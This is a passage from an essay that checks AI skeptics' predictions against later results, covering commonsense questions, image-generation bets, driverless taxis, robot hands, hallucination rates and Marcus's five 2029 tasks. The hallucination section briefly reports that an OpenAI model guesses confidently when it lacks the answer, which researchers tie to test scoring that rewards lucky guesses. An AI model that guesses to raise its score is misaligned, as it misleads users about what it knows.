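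The claim that this would never happen has been refuted. GPT-4 could easily answer such questions in March 2023. A current chatbot usually adds the exceptions, such as a shove so sudden that it leaves the object behind.

Even GPT-3, which was trained on text without images, had learned something about objects that rest on other objects. One prompt in Davis and Marcus's 2022 tests described someone who needs a bag of flour that is under a sack of potatoes, and GPT-3 correctly continued that you would have to lift the sack off.

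LeCun may have been right that nobody had written down that things on a surface usually move with it, but people often write about the consequences. They describe tea spilling when someone bumps the table, or a waiter carrying six glasses across the room on a tray. A model predicting the next word in millions of such passages will do better if it learns this fact. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, LeCun still thinks that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, which is a much broader claim than the one about the table.

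### Carrying a bridge across Egypt

In June 2022 *The Economist* published an essay by Hofstadter, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. They asked when someone had moved the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt "for the second time", and the answer was October 2016. Other answers were that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin will break into four parts if someone drops a jelly bean on it.

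Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a huge amount of absorbed text. He thought most users never noticed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in that text.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-3's task was to continue a text, and a question asked in a serious tone is usually followed by an answer. A LessWrong user called rictic tested this idea in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* by telling GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to any nonsense question, and it often did.

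Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. One of rictic's readers found some support for this when GPT-3 also replied "yo be real" to an obscure but sensible question, how large a house the writer Lysander Spooner grew up in. When another reader had the software choose the best of 20 attempts, the answer was that there was no record of the size. A third pointed out that the warning made the task much easier, because GPT-3 was no longer strongly biased toward treating the question as serious. These experiments suggest that GPT-3 contained more knowledge than Hofstadter's questions had brought out, but not that it understood the subject well.

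By the end of 2022, no warning was necessary. A comment under the same post reports that ChatGPT, which had just come out, handled all of Hofstadter's questions without one. Hofstadter had allowed that a future system might recognise absurd questions, but he had in mind one that combined language with sight, hearing and physical action. ChatGPT had only language. (One of his questions was not even absurd. He had asked for the record for walking across the English Channel, and a reader noted that an asylum seeker once walked it in about 11 hours, through the tunnel.)

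His essay was mainly about machine consciousness, which he thought was at least decades away. That claim cannot be scored because there is no agreed test for consciousness. He also asked readers not to hold him to it, since his record as a forecaster was not "particularly impressive".

A year later, in a 2023 interview discussed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse humans soon. He had argued for decades that minds depend on loops, so he was especially surprised that anything like deep thought could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

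### The raven, the llama and the fox

Image generators had a similar weakness. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it often put it on the astronaut. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, here the ability to combine objects and attributes as described. Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

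In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

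On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular". Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Many readers disagreed. Alexander withdrew his claim after the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five over whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer.

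| Images made in | Model | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Forecasters expected a faster result. On the site Metaculus, 85 people gave a combined probability of 90% that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder during 2023 (Metaculus, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022). No model did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.81.

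GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This refutes Vitor's claim, unless GPT-4o counts as a human-level intelligence. Alexander was right that ordinary progress would solve the problem, but it took about three years instead of a few months.

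### From a wrong answer to a limit

A wrong answer shows that a system is not fully reliable on questions of that kind. GPT-3's answer about the grape juice was good reason to doubt its advice on which liquids are safe to drink. Marcus and Davis found that GPT-3 got the question right when they recast it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. An optimist could say that GPT-3 must have had the knowledge, but Marcus and Davis replied that users cannot know in advance which wording will work. Both points are reasonable, because a model can have some knowledge and still often fail to use it.

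One wrong answer is weak evidence of how often a system fails. Suppose a critic tries 20 prompts on a model that gets 90% of such prompts right. The chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the chance is still about 18%. The failure may look equally silly in both cases, so readers who see only the failure cannot tell which model produced it.

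Single successes can mislead in the same way. Alexander's bet required only one correct image out of ten for each prompt, so a model that drew a scene correctly 20% of the time would have had an 89% chance of passing. GPT-4o did better than the bet required.

A critic who infers a lasting limit from a failure also needs a reason to think that better training or a larger model won't remove the cause. Marcus and Davis's one piece of evidence for this was that GPT-2, the previous model, had failed in the same ways, and by their account a hundred times more data had "helped, but only a bit". But a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. Otherwise, they relied on their theory that such systems learn only correlations between words. LeCun relied on a theory about what text leaves out, and Hofstadter on the idea that a system without concepts was babbling. The odd examples illustrated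 these theories but couldn't show that they were true.

### Did developers just patch the examples?

Skeptics have a serious reply to these later successes. They argue that developers read the critics too and can train a model on any failure that becomes famous, which corrects that mistake without fixing the general weakness behind it.

Some people suspected early that OpenAI was patching individual failures. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (March 2022) retested a question about a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier produced rambling replies about corn, krill and North Korean phones. Now it gave the same sensible answer every time, as it would if OpenAI had patched that question.

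In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet in 2025, but says that developers can build extra training data "to address any specific known problem". He found new failures within minutes. GPT-4o failed four times to draw a row of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads.

Marcus argues that the model succeeds on prompts people have already discussed and does worse on new ones. But his new prompt was also harder than those in the bet, since it asked for five figures in a fixed order, most of them with the wrong number of parts. A fairer comparison would use new prompts about as hard as those in the bet. Marcus mentions one, a scientist in a nightclub who holds a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee, and GPT-4o drew it correctly.

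*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) is more informative. Davis reran 17 prompts that he and Marcus had first tried in autumn 2022, such as a rabbit with four ears and a bicycle with no wheels. He gave ChatGPT three attempts at each and explained what was wrong after each failure. In November 2024 it failed on 11 of the 17. In July 2025 it failed on only four of those, and on one new prompt, a bicycle with both pedals visible.

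Patching individual prompts does not explain this pattern well. Davis and Marcus had published the prompts in 2022, yet ChatGPT still failed on most of them two years later. Within another eight months, many of them worked. A general improvement in the image generator is a more likely cause.

The evidence on text is thinner but similar. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reports that in June 2022 Alexander also tried new prompts similar to Marcus's and found no sign that OpenAI had fixed the answers to the famous ones by hand. When GPT-4 passed in 2023, a reader reworded a couple of the prompts, and it did just as well. Another reader pointed out that web pages about GPT-3's blunders mostly contain the wrong answers, so a model that merely copied them would have repeated the mistakes.

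Larger tests with new questions, such as the planning tasks of 2025, also count against patching as the main explanation. So does everyday use, since a programmer who asks an agent to fix a private company's code gives it a problem that no critic has published.

The skeptics are right, however, that new failures keep appearing. At the end of 2024, in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, Davis and Marcus agreed that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but they reported others. One OpenAI model's answers seemed to imply that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and the model confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing.

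A question that spread in 2026 is even simpler. It usually asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. Many models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, found that most of the models tested still failed in May, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The test is small (the first round, in March, had 20 runs on nine systems), and stronger models have come out since. But the mistake is the same kind that Marcus and Davis found in 2020, in which a model follows a familiar pattern and misses an obvious fact about the situation. It also shows that publishing a failure doesn't always get it fixed quickly.

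In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking for a spider without one particular leg. Earlier image generators had drawn all eight legs. ChatGPT Images 2.0 left out a leg, but the wrong one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended Marcus and Davis for inventing new questions as models improve, arguing that scientists normally refine their tests as they learn more. That is fair if the aim is to find out how a model works. But if the aim is to assess predictions, each new question counts as a new claim, and a model's failure on it doesn't make an earlier prediction about the old questions correct.

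Marcus has at least put a date on his prediction. He expects that people will still easily find failures of compositionality at the end of 2027 "because of limitations inherent in LLMs". If they do, he will be right that the systems of 2027 are unreliable, but the failures alone won't show that the limitations are inherent.

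## Predictions drawn from experience with deployed systems

Other skeptics focused less on a system's best performance than on whether it was reliable, affordable and able to run without many people supporting it. Rodney Brooks made this case through dated predictions, the easiest form to check. He published them in January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

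### How Brooks chose his dates

Brooks sorted technologies by how much of them already existed outside the laboratory. If nobody had demonstrated an idea, he considered it "a long, long way off", and even a working prototype had a long way to go. Only small changes to something already in wide use might come soon, and even then people might not want them. His example was IPv6, a new addressing system that engineers defined in 1996 because the internet was running out of addresses. Although nothing technical stood in its way, by the end of 2017 it carried only roughly 2% to 20% of internet traffic, depending on the category. Brooks admitted that, by his own rules, he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010.

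In 1987 a team in Munich led by Ernst Dickmanns had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later, the first cars with nobody inside had only just appeared on public roads. In an essay on mistaken AI forecasts, Brooks (2017) explained that people expect the wait to be shorter because they judge machines as they judge people. When a person does one task well, we can usually guess what else that person can do, but the same guess about a machine is often wrong.

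Brooks gave most entries on his list one or more of three labels. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, and "BY 2040" means by the end of 2040. "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He said his milestones for driverless cars were about "viable sustainable businesses", so a demonstration would not count.

In mid-2026 Brooks closed the tables. He marked seven entries before their dates arrived, because he thought the outcome was already clear, and left 19 open. The table below covers the entries most relevant to the argument about deep learning. For an entry with a deadline, "held so far" means that the predicted event happened by the deadline or that the deadline has not yet passed.

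| Entry | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's own mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Correct | Held so far |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, marked early | Held so far |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Partly refuted |
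| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open | Held so far |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | Correct | Held so far |
| Conversational agents in use that keep long-term context and avoid obvious patterns | 2025 | Too optimistic | Partly refuted |
| Stories in the popular press that the deep learning era is over | BY 2020 | Correct | Held so far |
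| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct | Held so far |

### Rare cases on the road

Marcus warned in 2016 that rare situations would hold back driverless cars, and there is an endless variety of them on the road. If something happens once in a million miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year will probably never see it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September 2026. Its cars there would have met the same situation about 33 times in those three months.

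Several companies gave up before they got that far. Uber handed over its driverless car division in December 2020, along with $400 million. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion, as Brooks (2023) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01*. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. One of its cars then dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and disbanded Cruise a year later.

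Waymo continued to expand. At the end of 2020 its goal was 100 rides a week, which Brooks (2021) cited in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* to show how small the service was. In September 2026 it gave 1,528,823 rides in California, or about 357,000 a week. By October it was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas with at least 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Brooks had pointed out in January 2026 that Waymo was promising nothing for cities with heavy snow, but it opened in Denver in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

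The safety figures are mostly good. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California from July to September, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that Hubbard could compare. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so the rate is a poor measure of how Waymo compares with human drivers. Waymo's own study of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 found 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that the promise of safer driving was not holding up. He stressed that all the companies together had driven only about 70 million miles, which is a little over twice what Waymo now drives in California every three months.

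Waymo's cars have handled freeway construction zones badly. The company took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began letting them back at the end of July. In November, after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered them off again because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). Waymo then recalled 4,488 cars over 11 cases in which a car had entered closed freeway lanes. Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) reported that the company had no final fix by late November. Brooks raised this sort of problem in 2017, when he worried about temporary signs that drivers have to read.

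Rare cases did delay driverless cars by years and make them expensive, which may be all Marcus meant. But the cars provide a million and a half rides a month, so he was wrong if he meant that rare cases would keep them off the roads until AI worked in some quite different way.

Brooks's prediction about 50 cities looks safe, though less safe than he thought when he assessed it. He assumed that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in a single year. From 15 areas, it would have to grow a little more than threefold. The result also depends on whether one counts cities or metropolitan areas, because one area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities. Phoenix, Mesa and Chandler, for example, are all on that list and in the same area.

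### Is a car driverless if people help it?

The hardest prediction to score is Brooks's claim that driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger likes would arrive no earlier than 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks repeats his comment from a year earlier that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this" eight years early. He does not count the prediction as a miss. In 2025 he introduced the mark "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he said would take longer but that depend on people behind the scenes.

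Brooks describes three groups of people who help driverless taxis operate. Customer agents take calls from passengers inside the car. Other staff can send the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn about $20 for small jobs like shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks says that in 2018 everyone was promising cars that needed none of this help. The staff also cost money, and the whole commercial point of a driverless taxi was to save the cost of a driver.

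A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports his case. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Any one car rarely meets a dead light, but in a power cut hundreds of cars do at once. A company that hires enough people for an ordinary day will have too few during a power cut, when the city most needs clear streets.

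There is a good deal to say on the other side. The 2018 entry does not mention remote staff. Brooks spelled out a year later that "driverless" ruled out a person operating the car remotely, but by his own account Waymo's staff do less than that, since they give advice and the car does the driving. They also seem to give it much less often than he believed. In 2025 he cited reports of human input every one to two miles. The California figures for July to September 2026 show 161,824 stops for remote help, or one every 206 miles. (These are stops, so they may leave out advice given to a moving car.)

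If each ride lasts 15 minutes and each stop takes five minutes of somebody's time, then by a rough calculation Waymo's 4.08 million rides in those months would have needed about a million hours of human driving. The stops needed about 13,500 hours, or just over 1% of that. The actual staff time is higher, because staff have to be on duty even when nothing is happening, but people no longer do most of the driver's work.

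Brooks has also been inconsistent. When he scored his prediction about 50 cities, he counted services with remote staff, which made the prediction easier to refute, though it still held. If he had applied the same rule to his prediction for 2032, he would have had to record something close to a miss.

Brooks has two better defences of his prediction than pointing to the remote staff. First, he specified in 2018 that a milestone means a sustainable business. Waymo had revenue of about $350 million a year when he wrote his January 2026 scorecard, but that does not make it profitable, and 47.9% of its miles in California in the third quarter carried no passenger. Second, his entry required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. Brooks, who often rides with Waymo, complains that it chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. Waymo therefore provides a weaker form of the service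 he described, so the entry is partly refuted.

His strict definition has also lost him credit. In May 2022 he took three rides with Cruise in San Francisco, and the following January he called the service "truly driverless". It ran late at night, in good weather, with about 32 cars. This was close to what he had described for the first driverless taxis, and 2022 was the opening date he had given. When Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time, he withdrew the description and so gave up his most impressive correct prediction.

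Brooks was less successful at predicting the order of events. He expected driverless taxis to spread to dozens of cities using marked stops before any could stop where the passenger wanted. He also expected special freeway lanes for driverless cars, and garages where cars would park themselves. Companies went straight to door-to-door service, and nobody built the lanes. The lanes and the garages both count as correct "no earlier than" predictions, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), Brooks asked whether he deserved credit for them, since no one was working on either. He deserves very little, because these predictions, like untested claims about common sense, were never put to the test.

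### Hands, homes and conversation

Robots that handle objects have improved much more slowly than driverless cars. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the robot hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years. By January 2026 he saw real progress in suction grippers, which can pick items out of a jumbled pile, but very little in hands with fingers. He thinks more training data will not be enough. People find things by touch, hold several small objects in one hand and steady a heavy box against a hip, all of which depends on sensing and controlling force. In his view, current training methods mostly ignore those forces and treat a robot like a character in a video game. His prediction about dexterous hands has held so far, which is unsurprising because the earliest date he gave for them was 2030.

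Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026. Amazon's Astro can map a house within minutes but cannot climb a step, and Brooks says that the "homes" where humanoid robots perform are film sets with wide walkways and no people. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company released a film of a humanoid carrying a package from a van to a front porch, past one parked scooter and up three steps. Brooks wrote that, seven years later, robots were not much closer to doing even that in reality.

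Here too he decides what counts. He excludes small four-legged robots that can climb stairs because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful once upstairs, but the 2018 entry required only a robot that could navigate. His better objection is that these robots slip and cannot open doors. The entry has held on that ground, since a robot that cannot open doors cannot get around most homes.

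Brooks may have been too hard on himself about conversational agents. He expected agents that kept long-term context and did not fall into recognisable patterns to be in use in 2025. In January 2024 he judged that ChatGPT avoided recognisable patterns but lacked long-term context, because it could use only the text in its context window. Two years later he still thought so, and concluded that he had been too optimistic. But by then OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, which is at least a modest form of long-term context. His judgement that ChatGPT avoided recognisable patterns is more doubtful, since many readers can now recognise a chatbot's prose within a paragraph.

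### The "next big thing"

Brooks's five 2018 predictions about the standing of deep learning are all about people's opinions of it. He predicted when academics, technical journalists, the popular press and investors would notice its limits, and when people would agree on a successor. These predictions can come true even if the opinions are mistaken.

Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he marked the prediction correct, citing a headline in *The Economist*, "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". That headline is only about AI having limits. A January 2019 article in *MIT Technology Review* would have been a better example, because it analyzed thousands of research papers and suggested that the deep learning era might be coming to an end. Such stories did appear, as Brooks predicted,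 but they were wrong.

By January 2023 Brooks had admitted to being too pessimistic in only one prediction, that investors would not realise before 2021 that a start-up needed more than deep learning. He decided that they had realised sooner. Investors then put enormous sums into companies whose main product was a large neural network.

In the 2021 scorecard, Brooks also compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and predicted that its random rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". This prediction was refuted in 2022, when GitHub began selling Copilot, a programming assistant built on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code.

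Brooks nevertheless counts language models as a success for his prediction about the "next big thing" beyond deep learning. He had said that it would come between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published the key paper. ChatGPT became famous in 2023, and the transformer paper dated from 2017. Brooks first gave himself this mark in his January 2024 scorecard. Hiltzik (2024) brought the scorecard to a wider public in the *Los Angeles Times* with *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, which presented Brooks as someone who could put the hype in perspective.

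Language models, however, are deep learning. Brooks says in the 2026 scorecard that they are built on the same kind of network, with many more layers. In January 2022, before ChatGPT, he reviewed the candidates for the next big thing, including transformers, and called them all derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction".

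Brooks's best defence is a reply he wrote under the original post in 2018. A commenter whom he addressed as Yann had objected that deep learning was not going away and suggested that he write "supervised learning" instead, meaning training on examples that people have labelled. Brooks answered that he expected the techniques to stay, but that the excitement would move to a new "poster child", which applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. Language models fit that description well. But he wrote "beyond deep learning" in the entry, and the grade he threatened to give himself in 2022 shows that he still read it that way. The prediction stays open until the end of 2027. It would already have come true with the commenter's wording, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text.

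### Mistakes that someone has to catch

Brooks first used ChatGPT to ask how to adapt an old program to Apple's new chips. It gave him detailed instructions with library calls whose names looked exactly right. None of the calls existed, which ChatGPT's reply confirmed when he asked for the documentation. Marcus had made the general point in 2018 that deep networks' answers often cannot be fully trusted.

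How often a model's answers are false depends on how readily it guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions chosen for their difficulty. The models had to answer without looking anything up.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

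The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, but the older one guessed when it lacked the answer. OpenAI's researchers blame the usual way of scoring tests, which gives credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

Letting a model search the web does not remove the problem. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists checked about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers and major errors of fact in 20%. Both measurements are more than a year old, and the best models of December 2026 may do much better, but nobody has built a model that makes no such mistakes.

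Marcus's claim has therefore held so far, but it was a safe one, because no human expert is "fully trusted" either. In practice, how easily someone can catch a mistake matters more. People rely heavily on models in programming and mathematics because a programmer can run the code and a proof checker can test every step, but nobody can check a driverless taxi's decision to enter a closed lane before the car is in it. Brooks similarly says that the useful work lies in constraining language models, and he names coding assistants as a field where this has brought real progress.

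In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), [Mazeika and colleagues] measured how often an AI agent's work is good enough to sell. They gave agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and video animation. Each project came with the client's brief, any files the work required and the version a paid professional had delivered. Human judges compared the two versions and decided whether a reasonable client would find the agent's at least as good. The best agent met that standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

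At the time this was excellent evidence for the skeptics. Models had reached gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad three months earlier, but they failed at nearly all the work that freelancers do. The best score then rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic gives a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

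The best of these agents would still disappoint a client who used them for everything more often than not, and the client would have to check the work closely to find the failures. But the agents have improved far faster than anything in Brooks's tables. He bases his view of how slowly technology spreads largely on machines that someone has to build, insure and repair. A company with a better agent does not have to manufacture cars or wait for a city's permission, and clients can reject bad work before it does harm.

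## Five tasks that AI was predicted to fail in 2029

On 30 May 2022 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. Marcus replied the next day in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listing five tasks that he said AI would still fail in 2029. Unlike Brooks, who staked only his reputation on his dates, Marcus offered to bet $100,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks.

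The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and within days other backers had raised it to $500,000. The futurist Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, urged Musk to accept the bet or admit that he had been guessing, but he never accepted.

Marcus adapted the tasks from a list he had written with Ernest Davis and arranged them from those most people find easiest to those that need the most expertise. Each prediction begins "In 2029, AI will not be able to".

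| What AI will not be able to do | Provisional verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on" | Partly refuted | Models can answer questions about films, but it is unclear how well they follow a new full-length one. |
| "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc." | Partly refuted | Models can take in a whole novel, but "reliably" has no pass mark. |
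| "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Held so far | Robots are still far from this. |
| "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", starting from a plain description or a conversation with a non-expert | Partly refuted | Agents write programs of this length, but the programs have bugs. |
| "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and turn them into "a symbolic form suitable for symbolic verification" | Refuted | Agents have converted some of the longest and hardest proofs ever published. |

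If AI can already do one of the five tasks, that counts against Marcus, because AI is very unlikely to lose the ability before 2029. It may or may not learn to do the remaining tasks by then. All five predictions are about AI in general, so successes by hybrid systems count too.

### Films, novels and kitchens

Marcus's film task requires a program to name a film's characters and explain their conflicts and motivations. In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model answering questions about a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, and later models accept longer videos. But a well-known film is a poor test, because models have been trained on reviews and plot summaries of it. A convincing test would use new films and include questions about what no character says aloud, such as why someone lied.

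Novels are easier for a language model, since a whole book fits into its input. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested models on 67 recent novels. People who had read the books wrote pairs of similar statements, one true and one false, and a model had to judge both correctly to get credit for the pair. GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Human readers found the task easy, so on that evidence Marcus was still right in 2024.

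Models have improved a great deal since then. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave AI a 99% chance of passing the novel task before 2030. Whether it has already passed depends on how many wrong answers "reliably" allows, which Marcus never specified.

The kitchen task extends a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's house. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot putting dishes in the sink in homes that were not in its training data. Cooking also requires the control of touch and force that home robots still lack. Working in an "arbitrary" kitchen is an ordinary requirement, because a competent human cook can find the pans in an unfamiliar kitchen within minutes.

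### Ten thousand lines without a bug

No human programmer could reliably pass the code task as Marcus wrote it. If a very careful programmer leaves an average of one bug per 1,000 lines, scattered at random, a 10,000-line program has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having none. Testing couldn't confirm that such a program was free of bugs, because a test can reveal only the bugs it triggers.

Manifold has a prediction market on this task, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. Its judge called "bug-free" silly and untestable, so he rewrote the task to accept code with no more bugs than a human's version would have. In July 2025, traders put the chance of an AI meeting this standard at 80%. Marcus's own letter supports the change, since he defined general intelligence as having "reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

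Marcus added that "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count." The market's judge dropped this rule because he did not know what Marcus meant by it, and asked whether Marcus wanted an AI that wrote everything in assembly, the most basic kind of code. The judge will accept code that relies on libraries no more than human programmers' code normally does. But the rule does address a real problem. Early in 2026, agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, in about 100,000 lines. Critics objected that it relied on an existing compiler for one part of building Linux, as Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues note in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026). A web browser built by agents drew the stronger accusation that all the difficult parts came from open-source projects.

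AI can now write long programs, but they often have faults. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a test in which Claude Code was asked to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model. The result ran, but it had so many errors and missing parts that it was unusable. The author gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026, and 50% by late 2027. A good human programmer would probably need several tries too, but would notice the missing parts before handing it over.

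### What it takes to formalize a proof

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it as code that a proof checker such as Lean can test. The first step is to state the theorem, which is easy to get wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One could try to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as meaningful, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

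That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes how an AI system translated a textbook rule for proving that something is true of everything. The rule had two conditions, which among other things stop people from generalizing from a special case. The system at first left both out, and Lean accepted the faulty rule.

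Lean also needs a definition of every concept in the statement. Many definitions are in Mathlib, a library built by Lean's users, but research mathematics often needs others. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

The next stage is writing the proof in Lean, which requires even the steps a mathematician might skip with the word "clearly". Agents break the argument into small results, write code for each one, read Lean's error messages and try again. Someone then compiles the full proof and runs a program called Comparator to check that the theorem matches a trusted statement and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

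### From a textbook to the enormous theorem

Language models became able to do most of this work during 2025. That September, Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss, guided by experts, had formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. In March 2026, Gloeckle and colleagues reported that agents had formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages for about $100,000. Some agents wrote the statements, some wrote the proofs, and others reviewed the work and sent it back for changes.

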